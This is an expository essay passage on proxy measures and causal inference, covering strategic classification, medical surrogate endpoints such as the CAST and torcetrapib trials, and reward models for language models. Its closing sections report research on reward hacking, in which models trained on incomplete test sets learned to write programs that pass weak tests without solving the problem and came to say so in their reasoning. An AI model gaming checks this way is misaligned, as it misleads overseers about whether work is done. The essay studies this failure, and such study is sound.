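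Miller and colleagues show that a rule doesn't always have to ignore every feature that doesn't cause the outcome in order to avoid gaming, and that checking whether it ignores them is not a complete test of the rule. In their example, X causes Y and Y causes Z. These could be study, knowledge and an exam mark. The rule rewards only the mark, which has no effect on knowledge. Suppose that the cost of changing study by s and the mark by t is ½(s² − st + 1.25t²). Raising the mark by 1 then costs 0.625 on its own but only 0.5 if the student also studies 0.5 more. The student's best response is to do both, and knowledge rises by 0.5.

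If the middle term has a plus sign, because studying and cheating take up the same evenings, the best response still raises the mark by 1, but students study 0.5 less and their knowledge falls by 0.5. Only the sign of that term differs between the two cases. The rule, the causal graph and the original joint distribution are the same. To predict the effect of an incentive, the designer therefore needs to know which intervention people will choose, as well as having a causal model of marks and knowledge.

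An improvement may not be worth encouraging. For example, students might learn more by giving up sleep. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) therefore lets the designer label features as desirable or undesirable separately from whether they cause the outcome. Miller and colleagues cite work that defends some gaming as a legitimate way for people to exercise control over the rules used to judge them.

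### Designing incentives requires causal inference

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* defines the good incentives problem, in which a designer knows the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, along with the cost of every change. The designer must find a rule with I(f) greater than zero or correctly report that none exists. In their main theorem, Miller and colleagues prove that any method that always solves this problem could be used to find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph, given only which variables have an arrow between them.

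The proof is a reduction that uses the method to find the direction of each causal arrow. Take two connected variables, A and B, and treat B as the outcome. Choose a cost function that makes changing A free and makes any other change cost more than a person could gain from the rule, so that people will change only A. If A causes B, rewarding people for a suitable value of A will raise B, so the method must return a rule. If B causes A, changing A has no effect on B, so the method must report that no rule exists. Running the method once for each connected pair therefore gives the direction of every arrow.

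In the version of the homework example that included students' interest, the forward, reverse and common-cause models all had the same joint distribution. In each model, one arrow connects homework with interest and another connects interest with knowledge. Two questions about incentives are enough to tell the models apart:

| Question | Forward | Reverse | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rule that rewards homework raise interest? | Yes | No | No |
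| Can a rule that rewards interest raise knowledge? | Yes | No | Yes |

Each model gives a different pair of answers, so the school can't answer both questions from its records, however clever its method. (The theorem itself requires variables with a limited range, which normal variables don't have, but the answers in the table don't depend on that.)

The theorem also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that, for each arrow from A to B, some way of choosing A raises the average of B. Miller and colleagues show that many models with additive noise meet the second condition. They also give an exception, in which B is A multiplied by an independent random number that averages zero. A then affects how widely B varies, but no choice of A changes B's average.

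They also prove a similar result about costs. Some earlier work assumed that a change costs people something only if it raises their true quality, and that larger improvements cost more. Building such a cost function from data also requires causal knowledge, because the causal arrows can be recovered from the function. In a linear example, if raising a feature by one unit and lowering it by one unit both cost nothing, the feature has no effect on quality.

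Miller and colleagues say that these are not hardness results. The results add no obstacle beyond the usual limits of causal inference, which a designer can overcome by experimenting. The theorem excludes only a method that is always right yet contains no causal information, so a designer without causal knowledge might still find a good rule by luck.

People's responses to a rule can supply some of that information. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes a method that retrains a regression model on successive batches of people. Each batch has adapted to the latest rule, and their changes help to reveal which variables are causal. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) mentions another approach, which uses the published rules as instrumental variables, much as the school could use teachers who set different numbers of past papers.

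Horowitz and Rosenfeld ask whether a rule still predicts accurately after people respond to it. They divide the recorded features into causal ones and correlative ones, which are only correlated with an unobserved cause of the outcome. If a rule uses only correlative features, people who change their features keep their old outcomes, so the relation between features and outcomes changes. If a rule uses only causal features, and these are independent of the unobserved causes, people who change their features get the outcomes typical of their new features. The rule then changes how many people have each feature value but doesn't change the relation between features and outcomes. Horowitz and Rosenfeld point out that a designer who optimises accuracy won't necessarily improve outcomes the most.

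*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) finds another advantage of causal features. Suppose a hidden variable makes the outcome uncertain only for people whose features fall within a limited range. If people are willing to change enough, a rule based on causal features leads them to move out of that range, and its error can fall to the lowest possible level. A rule based on spurious correlations risks encouraging people to game it.

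### One score, two ways to raise it

The advice to use causal features doesn't help when people can raise the only available feature either honestly or dishonestly. In *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024) give the example of a college that sees only exam scores. A student can raise their score by studying or by hiring an impostor to sit the exam, and the college can't predict which will happen by classifying the score as causal or non-causal.

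*Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) explains that many earlier models avoided this difficulty by allowing only one kind of response. Models of gaming assume that the features people can change don't affect the outcome. Some models of improvement assume that people can change the features only through their underlying effort, so gaming is impossible. Miller and colleagues allow both kinds of response, but they treat an action as a known change in features, with a cost that depends on that change. Xie and colleagues object that a student doesn't know in advance what score they would get, and that an impostor may charge the same fee however much the score rises.

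In their model, every unqualified student either cheats or studies. The college catches a cheat with probability ε, and a cheat who is not caught gets a score drawn from the distribution for qualified students. A student who studies becomes qualified with probability q. Otherwise, they remain unqualified, but their score tends to improve a little.

Suppose that q = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, and that the pass mark admits 70 per cent of qualified students and 40 per cent of those who studied but did not become qualified. A cheat gets in with probability 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. A student who studies gets in with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 49 per cent. If a place at the college is worth 1, a student will cheat unless cheating costs over 0.14 more than studying. If the college instead catches 40 per cent of cheats, their chance of getting in falls to 42 per cent, and a student will cheat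 only if cheating costs at least 0.07 less than studying.

Of the students who studied and got in, 43 per cent are qualified, compared with none of the cheats who got in. Yet the cheats' scores have the same distribution as those of students who were already qualified, so the scores alone cannot be used to tell these two groups apart.

The pass mark affects which action students choose. Xie and colleagues prove that if q + ε is at least 1, a higher pass mark always makes cheating more likely. If the sum is below 1, cheating becomes more common as the pass mark rises, then less common. They also simulated responses to a lending rule using American credit scores, with assumed costs and with q = 0.3 and ε = 0.5. When the lender ignored people's responses, 33 per cent of unqualified white applicants and 51 per cent of unqualified Black applicants cheated. When the lender accounted for those responses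 in choosing its thresholds, the figures fell to 21 and 28 per cent. Giving extra weight to the benefit from successful improvement lowered the thresholds further and reduced cheating to 14 and about 16 per cent, at a small cost to the lender.

In simulations from *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a firm that equalised its decision rates between groups to make its decisions fairer could weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve if it did not anticipate how the groups would respond. A firm that did anticipate their responses could meet the same fairness criteria and preserve that incentive.

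To choose a pass mark in this way, the college needs to estimate how often it catches cheats, how often studying succeeds and how burdensome each action is for students. Xie and colleagues propose controlled experiments to estimate these quantities, and cite Miller and colleagues' argument as the reason experiments are necessary. Xie and colleagues' objection therefore does not refute the theorem, but it means the college has to investigate the effects of students' actions as well as the causal role of the score.

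## Medical surrogates: correlates tested by intervention

Medical researchers routinely run randomised experiments like the homework lottery, so they have tested many proxies by acting on them.

A surrogate endpoint is a marker that researchers measure in place of illness or survival. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) contrasts such markers, which include laboratory tests, scans and physical signs of disease, with direct measures of how patients feel, function and survive. Surrogates are attractive because a blood test can show a drug's effect within weeks, while a trial that counts deaths may need thousands of patients and several years. The surrogate is the proxy M, and the patient's health is the goal G. A trial intervenes on the treatment, not on M itself, so it tests the drug's effect on M together with the drug's other effects.

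### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These irregular rhythms are associated with death from heart disease, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that suppressing them was enough to get a drug approved.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives. Its patients had had a heart attack between 6 days and 2 years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes how doctors first gave patients the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats were suppressed entered the randomised trial. Half of them then took the drug and half took a placebo.

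NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final death counts for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. The deaths listed by cause in the table add up to those totals.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

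Deaths more than doubled, and since randomisation gave the two groups similar hearts, the drugs must have caused the difference. Suppressing the extra beats would not have affected survival if they were only a sign of a damaged heart. The drugs most likely had a second effect. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* links the deaths to scar tissue and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts, although the original investigators called the mechanism unknown.

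CAST alone doesn't show whether the extra beats contribute to sudden death, because a harmful second effect of the drugs could have outweighed a real benefit of suppressing the beats. In the first two weeks of a later trial of a third drug, moricizine, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it. Over the longer term, irregular heartbeats caused 49 deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Suppression therefore brought no visible benefit with this drug either. This suggests that the extra beats themselves have little effect, though the evidence for a harmful second effect is stronger.

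These results are specific to the patients studied as well as the drugs tested. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went too far in extending CAST's findings from people with recent heart attacks to people with many other heart conditions.

### Raising HDL cholesterol

HDL cholesterol is the cholesterol carried by high-density lipoprotein particles in the blood. Armitage, Holmes and Preiss (2019), in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*, cite observational studies in which people whose HDL cholesterol was 15 mg/dl higher had a 22 per cent lower risk of coronary heart disease. The drug torcetrapib raises HDL cholesterol by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles.

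*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the ILLUMINATE trial. All 15,067 patients took atorvastatin, which lowers LDL (low-density lipoprotein) cholesterol, and a random half also took torcetrapib. The investigators planned to follow them for an average of 4.5 years but stopped the trial after a median of 550 days, on the advice of its safety board. The figures for deaths below come from Armitage and colleagues, and the rest come from the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010).

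| | With torcetrapib | Atorvastatin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,533 | 7,534 |
| Change in HDL cholesterol (mg/dl) | +34.2 | +0.5 |
| Change in LDL cholesterol (mg/dl) | −21.5 | +0.9 |
| Change in systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | +5.4 | +0.9 |
| Major cardiovascular events | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Deaths | 93 | 59 |

HDL cholesterol rose by 72 per cent. If raising HDL had the effect predicted from the observational correlation, the risk of heart disease would have fallen by about 43 per cent. Instead, the rate of major cardiovascular events rose by 25 per cent and the death rate by 58 per cent.

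Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt in the body. Rader (2007), in *Illuminating HDL*, points out that other CETP inhibitors do not raise blood pressure in the same way, so this effect is specific to torcetrapib. He thinks it probably contributed to the cardiovascular deaths but finds the other deaths harder to explain. With torcetrapib, 24 patients died of cancer and 9 of infection, compared with 14 and none without it.

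Comparisons within the torcetrapib group do not establish the mechanism. Patients with larger falls in potassium, which aldosterone can cause, died more often, as one would expect if the hormone was responsible. But patients with larger rises in blood pressure died less often, and those with larger rises in HDL cholesterol had fewer cardiovascular events. These are only correlations, even though they come from a randomised trial, because nobody randomised patients to a large or small response. Patients' prior health could have affected both how they responded and whether they died.

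Williams, Murthy and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, looked for other effects in stored blood from 494 of the patients. Of the 986 proteins they could analyse, 200 changed over three months with torcetrapib, compared with 18 on atorvastatin alone. Many of the 200 are involved in immunity and inflammation, and eight in producing aldosterone or in its effects. An existing risk score based on nine proteins rose by about 1.1 percentage points relative to the atorvastatin-only group. The results show that torcetrapib did much more than change cholesterol, but not that any of the protein changes caused a death. Several of the researchers worked for the company that made the protein test.

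Barter and colleagues could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful, but trials of three other CETP inhibitors make that less likely. Armitage and colleagues compare all four drugs in a table that includes apolipoprotein B (apoB), a protein on LDL and related particles. The table also gives the hazard ratio, which is the event rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo.

| Drug | Change in HDL cholesterol | Change in apoB | Hazard ratio for major events |
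|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | +70% | −15% | 1.25 |
| Dalcetrapib | +27% | 0 | 1.04 |
| Evacetrapib | +132% | −19% | 1.01 |
| Anacetrapib | +104% | −18% | 0.91 |

Evacetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by about 60 mg/dl. In the observational studies, a difference that large would go with a risk about 60 per cent lower, but the drug did not change the event rate. Anacetrapib reduced events by 9 per cent, but according to Armitage and colleagues, the fall in apoB can explain all of that reduction. They consider dalcetrapib the purest test of raising HDL, since it left apoB unchanged, but judge its trial inconclusive because it could have missed a small benefit.

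The ILLUMINATE result therefore probably has two causes, which are that HDL cholesterol has little or no protective effect when a drug raises it this way, and that torcetrapib also did harm by another route. The other harm alone would be a strained explanation, because if raising HDL cholesterol had cut the risk by 43 per cent, the drug's other effects would have had to more than double the risk to produce the observed increase. *High-Density Lipoprotein* makes a similar argument, though it wrongly describes the 25 per cent rise in cardiovascular events as a rise in deaths.

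Genetic studies complicate this conclusion. Some people have high HDL cholesterol because they inherit a variant of the gene for the enzyme endothelial lipase. The variant can serve as an instrument, like the teachers who set different numbers of past papers. *CANHEART* reports that carriers should have had a 13 per cent lower risk of a heart attack if HDL cholesterol were protective, but that an early study found no reduction. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, which had 122,733 cases of coronary disease compared with about 21,000 in the early study, found that each copy of the variant lowered the odds of disease by 10 per cent.

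The later result doesn't necessarily mean that more HDL cholesterol is protective. The enzyme also changes the composition of HDL particles and may make them worse at picking up cholesterol, so the variant could help by improving the particles. Rader similarly expected ILLUMINATE to shift attention from the amount of HDL to how well it works. HDL cholesterol probably returns to the liver for disposal mainly through CETP, so a drug that blocks CETP can raise HDL cholesterol while hindering the process that was supposed to make HDL useful.

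### A surrogate that has held up

LDL cholesterol has been a much better surrogate under the same kind of test. Armitage and colleagues report that each 1 mmol/l (about 40 mg/dl) reduction in LDL lowers the risks of heart attack, ischaemic stroke and procedures to reopen coronary arteries by around a quarter after the first year. Their sources include a combined analysis of 26 randomised trials with 170,000 participants.

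Genetic evidence supports this. *CANHEART* reports how the odds of a heart attack change with a one-standard-deviation increase in LDL or HDL cholesterol. For LDL, the odds were 1.54 times as high in observational studies and 2.13 times as high when the difference was inherited. For HDL, they were 0.62 times as high in observational studies but 0.93 times as high when it was inherited, which is compatible with no effect. Both markers predict heart attacks, but the evidence that changing the marker changes the risk is much stronger for LDL.

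Even a good surrogate depends on how it is measured. The standard formula for LDL cholesterol assumes that a fasting patient's triglycerides, another blood fat, are all in one type of particle. CETP inhibitors such as anacetrapib move fats between particles. In two large trials, anacetrapib changed the relation between measured and actual LDL cholesterol, and the usual methods made the reduction look about twice as large as a more accurate method did. In one trial, the figures were 41 and 17 per cent.

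### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates. *Informed decision-making* gives his definition, under which a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this down into four requirements. The treatment must affect the outcome and the surrogate, the outcome must depend on the surrogate, and the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, the last requirement is

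P(G | M, Z) = P(G | M)

Once a doctor knows the marker, knowing whether the patient had the treatment does not improve the prediction. Prentice's original version applies the same condition to the rate at which events occur over time.

A surrogate that meets the requirement of capturing a treatment's whole effect on an outcome can provide more information about that effect than the outcome itself. *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* discusses a calculation for breast cancer in which recording predictors of death would give a trial nearly three times as much information about mortality as recording deaths. If the predictors capture the whole effect, the deaths add mostly noise. The paper accepts the calculation as technically correct but rejects the strategy, and considers the requirement itself the fundamental problem.

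Few surrogates could meet the requirement, since a drug that affects the outcome by any route other than through the marker will normally violate it. The requirement is also hard to verify, because researchers need a trial that recorded the true outcome and must then show that no effect of the drug remains after they account for the marker. A small trial may fail to detect a remaining effect that is large enough to matter.

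Hidden common causes create another problem. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* repeats Pearl's point that conditioning on a surrogate is different from controlling it in an experiment. A small model shows what can go wrong. Let U be a patient's general health, which nobody has measured, and let higher values of G be better:

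M := Z + U + e₁

G := M + dZ + U + e₂

U, e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normal variables. The number d is the drug's effect on the outcome by any route that bypasses the marker. Among patients who receive the same treatment, one more unit of M goes with 1.5 more units of G. The marker itself adds 1, and the other 0.5 arises because patients with a higher marker tend to be healthier. The table compares three drugs that all raise the marker by 1.

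| Drug | Direct effect, d | Total effect on G | Difference in G between treated and untreated patients with the same M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |
| B | +0.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| C | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 |

Drug A works entirely through the marker but fails Prentice's requirement. A treated patient with the same marker value as an untreated one needed the drug to reach it, so the treated patient is in worse general health on average. Drug B satisfies the requirement even though a third of its effect bypasses the marker, because its direct effect exactly offsets this difference in health. The marker predicts drug B's effect correctly, but only because of a coincidence that another drug won't share.

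*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criterion conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

### The surrogate paradox

Drug C harms people even though it raises a marker that has a positive effect on health, and the marker's correlation with health is 0.87 in both treated and untreated patients. Statisticians have called this the surrogate paradox since 2007. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) discusses how it can arise, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises that analysis as three questions about a proposed surrogate.

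One question is whether the treatment might harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Drug C does this, as did torcetrapib and very probably the CAST drugs. Another is whether a common cause (confounding) might explain the association between surrogate and outcome. In the past-papers example, a common cause was enough to make the slope positive even though the effect was harmful.

VanderWeele also asks whether the people whose surrogate the treatment changes might differ from those whose outcome depends on it. Suppose a drug raises the marker by 2 in 60 per cent of patients and not in the rest. Each unit of the marker worsens the outcome by 1 in the first group and improves it by 4 in the second. On average, the drug raises the marker by 1.2, and raising everyone's marker by one unit would improve the outcome by 1.0. But the drug affects the outcome only through the marker, which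 it raises only in the patients harmed by a higher marker, so it worsens the average outcome by 1.2. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, likewise note that unobserved confounders can produce the paradox even when both average effects are positive.

If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", a researcher can have more confidence in the surrogate, though this remains a subjective judgement. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three formal conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule the paradox out:

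1. Within each treatment group, patients with a higher marker are more likely to have an outcome above any given level.
2. Treated patients are at least as likely as untreated ones to have a marker above any given level.
3. Among patients with the same marker value, treated patients are at least as likely as untreated ones to have an outcome above any given level.

If the untreated patients had the treated group's marker values but kept their own relation between marker and outcome, their outcomes would improve or stay the same, by the first two conditions. Replacing that relation with the treated group's, which by the third condition is at least as good, gives the treated group's outcomes. These are therefore no worse than the untreated group's.

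Drugs A and C both violate the third condition. Drug A can still help patients because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Researchers can check all three conditions in a randomised trial that records both the marker and the outcome. But someone who wants to use a surrogate for a new drug has no outcomes yet, so they have to assume that the drug's other effects don't violate the third condition.

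### Patients and trials

Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) took a different approach to validation in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, and later extended it with colleagues to data from many trials. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) defines the two quantities this method estimates. Individual-level association is how strongly the surrogate and the outcome are related among patients, after adjusting for treatment. Trial-level association is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome.

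The trial-level figure is a correlation, usually given as R², the square of the correlation coefficient. But each data point is a pair of effects from a randomised trial, one on the surrogate and one on the clinical outcome, so the figure can be informative about interventions, like the correlation across the employer's four actions.

In the model of the three drugs, the individual-level correlation and the trial-level association can differ widely. Suppose researchers test many drugs whose effects on the marker have a standard deviation of 1, and whose direct effects average zero and vary independently of those on the marker. The individual-level correlation is 0.87 however much the direct effects vary, but the trial-level association changes with that variation.

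| Standard deviation of direct effects | Trial-level R² | Smallest effect on the marker that predicts a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Any increase |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 5.88 |

The last column gives the surrogate threshold effect, which is how much a drug must raise the marker before the 95 per cent range of its predicted benefit excludes zero. The calculation assumes that the direct effects are normally distributed and that the researchers know the relation exactly. With real trials, uncertainty about the relation raises the threshold.

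This is close to current practice. *Evaluation of Minimal Residual Disease as a Surrogate for Progression-Free Survival* (2026), a review of blood cancer trials, reports that researchers estimate both associations, then estimate the threshold if the surrogate looks promising. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) calls the analysis of many trials the gold standard, but adds that it needs untestable assumptions that researchers often leave implicit.

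It also needs many trials. Across the four CETP inhibitors, the R² between the change in HDL cholesterol and the hazard ratio is about 0.13. Four trials are far too few for a reliable estimate, especially when they differed in length and in how they defined an event, and torcetrapib's second effect dominates the result.

### A drug with a new mechanism

Even a perfect trial-level association doesn't show that the marker causes the outcome. Suppose every drug in a class lowers blood pressure, which prevents strokes, and also changes the level of a protein that has no effect on strokes, in proportion to the drop in blood pressure. Across trials of these drugs, the change in the protein would predict the reduction in strokes exactly. A new drug that changed the protein without affecting blood pressure would prevent no strokes.

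The trials randomised patients to drugs, but the drugs were not a random sample of the possible ways to change the marker. The association therefore applies to treatments that resemble those already tested. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) partly addresses this by letting the relation differ between classes of treatment, while still using evidence from each class to estimate the others. This helps when a class has had a few trials. For the first drug in a new class, the estimate depends entirely on other classes and on an assumption about how similar the classes are.

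Torcetrapib was the first CETP inhibitor to reach a large outcome trial. It lowered LDL cholesterol by about 22 mg/dl, which should have reduced the risk of major events by roughly 15 per cent, according to a relation based largely on statin trials. LDL is more trustworthy than most markers because its relation to heart disease also appears in genetic studies, where cholesterol differs for reasons unrelated to any drug. But its value as a surrogate does not indicate how a new molecule might affect aldosterone.

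## Reward models and test scores for language models

Developers of language models also need a quick substitute for a slow measurement. They want answers that people would judge to be good, but they can't ask people to judge every answer the model produces during training. So they use a limited set of human judgements to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Its score is the proxy M, and the quality of the answer is the goal G.

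### From comparisons to a score

People first compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, gives the two answers scores r₁ and r₂. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores into a prediction:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

If answer 1 scores one point higher than answer 2, the predicted chance that it is chosen is 73 per cent, and if it scores two points higher, 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predicted chances depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change them.

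The developer then looks for high-scoring answers, either by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, or by reinforcement learning, which trains the system to produce answers that score higher.

The comparisons are observational data. People judge whatever answers a system happened to write. Nobody assigned the length of those answers at random, and it varies together with their tone, detail and accuracy.

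### Answer length

People tend to prefer answers that contain more information, and these answers tend to be longer. Informativeness is then a common cause of length and quality, and a reward model trained on people's choices may learn to reward length. In that case, adding words to an answer causes its score to rise, but may not improve its quality, because readers may gain nothing from the extra words.

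Fokoué simulates this situation. A hidden variable U raises both the quality of an answer's content, C, and its length, L. People's preference Y depends only on content. The reward model observes length exactly, but it has only a noisy measurement of content, Ĉ. Some simple invented coefficients show what happens:

C := U + e₁

L := U + e₂

Ĉ := C + e₃

Y := 2C + e₄

If U and the noise terms are independent with variance 1, the best linear prediction of Y is 1.2Ĉ + 0.4L, where Ĉ is the noisy measurement of content and L is length. Even a perfectly fitted linear model gives length a positive weight, because length carries information about U, and therefore about content, that the noisy measurement misses. If the reward model could measure content exactly, the best weights would be 2 for content and 0 for length.

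Picking the best of ten existing answers by this score gives content 1.29 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.26 using Ĉ alone, so rewarding length helps slightly with selection. But padding an answer with 5 extra units of length raises its score by 2 without changing its content.

Fokoué's remedy is to estimate the effect of length separately from its association with content, which gives length a weight of about zero. This is correct because the simulation was designed so that length has no effect on preference. The simulation shows how a reward model could come to reward padding, but not how often real reward models do.

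### Measuring the effect on the score

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) argue in *RATE* that comparing a reward model's average scores for long and short answers mixes the effect of length with the effects of any other differences between them. They instead use a language model to rewrite each answer so that only one attribute changes, and then compare the scores.

The rewrites are imperfect because the language model also makes changes it was not asked to make. In one test, the researchers added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6, and a version rewritten to begin with a consonant scored −5.6, so beginning with a vowel appears to lower the score by two points. But the rewrite had also corrected the typing errors. When this version was rewritten to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions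 gives an effect of zero, as expected if the reward model ignores first letters.

On several leading reward models, this double rewriting gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it. They also examined a reward model designed to correct several biases of an earlier one, including a bias towards length. The improvement on length was smaller than it had appeared, and the correction may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

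The method assumes that unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions of rewriting, and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute being studied. The first assumption is doubtful for length, since a model may add information when asked to lengthen an answer and remove some when asked to shorten it. But that would probably exaggerate the effect of length, so it doesn't explain why the measured effects were small.

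Reber and colleagues measure the effect of length only on the score. To learn whether length affects quality, someone would have to show people the longer and shorter versions and record which they preferred.

### A gold model in place of people

Before these causal methods appeared, researchers had studied how quality changes as a developer pushes the score higher. The standard experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

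They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original system's. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 for n = 10 and 2.4 for n = 1,000. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

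The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Under best-of-n, the gold score rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data generally produced higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original system had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

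### What the curve leaves open

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of failure. They attribute part of the gap between the scores to regressional failure, but regressional failure alone could not make the gold score fall if the noise is normal. They think the fall is mainly due to extremal failure. For example, longer answers might always be better in the reward model's training data but stop being better beyond some length that the data don't include.

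Their example of causal failure is answer length, which correlates with quality only because both depend on how informative the answer is. They remark that in their experiments such a failure would look similar to a regressional one. An invented example shows why. Suppose the gold score rises by 0.64 points for each point of proxy score. This could be regression to the mean, as in the earlier example with normal noise. But the curve would be the same if 64 per cent of the gain in proxy score came from better content and 36 per cent from padding that readers ignore.

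A fall in the gold score is equally ambiguous. Very long answers may be worse even when the original system writes them, or the original system's long answers may be good while training lengthens answers by adding material that obscures the point. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could apply Garrabrant's test and examine answers of that length from the original system. They could also shorten the optimised answers without removing content and see which score changes.

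In Gao and colleagues' example of causal failure, informativeness makes answers longer. Picking the longer of two existing answers therefore tends to pick the more informative one, so their description of causal failure as a case in which selecting on a feature doesn't improve the goal is not quite right. The failure begins only when training makes answers longer without adding information. Best-of-n sampling can't do that, because it only chooses among answers the original system produced.

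In these experiments, the gold score also fell under best-of-n, so selection alone can produce the fall. The relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. If padding had been a large part of what reinforcement learning did, we might expect its gold score to be lower than that of best-of-n at the same proxy score. This is weak evidence that causal failure played a minor part.

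The gold model is itself a reward model, so if it gave padded answers higher scores, padding would raise its score without raising human approval. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

They also consider periodically training a new reward model on fresh judgements. If the developer divides the optimisation into k rounds, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts a gain of βd log k in the gold score. The length example suggests how new data could help. Suppose a system has begun to pad its answers by random amounts with variance 5, and people ignore the padding. Length is then less correlated with content in comparisons of these answers, so the best weight on length falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The fresh comparisons are still passive records, but of answers written after the intervention.

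### A rise and fall with a known mechanism

The 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, and the researchers didn't expect those models to exploit a reward model deliberately. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, report a more recent example that used programming problems. They rewarded models for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses, and used a complete set as the gold measure. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

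The mechanism is clear here because the researchers could run each program against both the incomplete and the complete tests. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and at most 0.1 on the complete ones. By the end of training, about 65 per cent of programs were hacks. These programs scored well on the incomplete tests without solving the problem, so the failure was causal.

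Beigi and colleagues also changed the tests. When they fixed some of the weaknesses, the models switched to exploiting the others. Hacking declined when they rewarded the models using the complete tests, but it returned quickly once they restored the incomplete ones. A curve recorded under one set of tests could not have shown how the models would respond to these changes.

The models' written reasoning also changed during training. In one example, the reasoning at step 40 treated an exploit as a correct solution, while the reasoning at step 140 stated that the program didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests. The models' answers to direct questions about what the tests would accept gave an early warning of hacking. Models that answered well later hacked more, even if they rarely hacked at the time.

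### Editing answers to train a reward model

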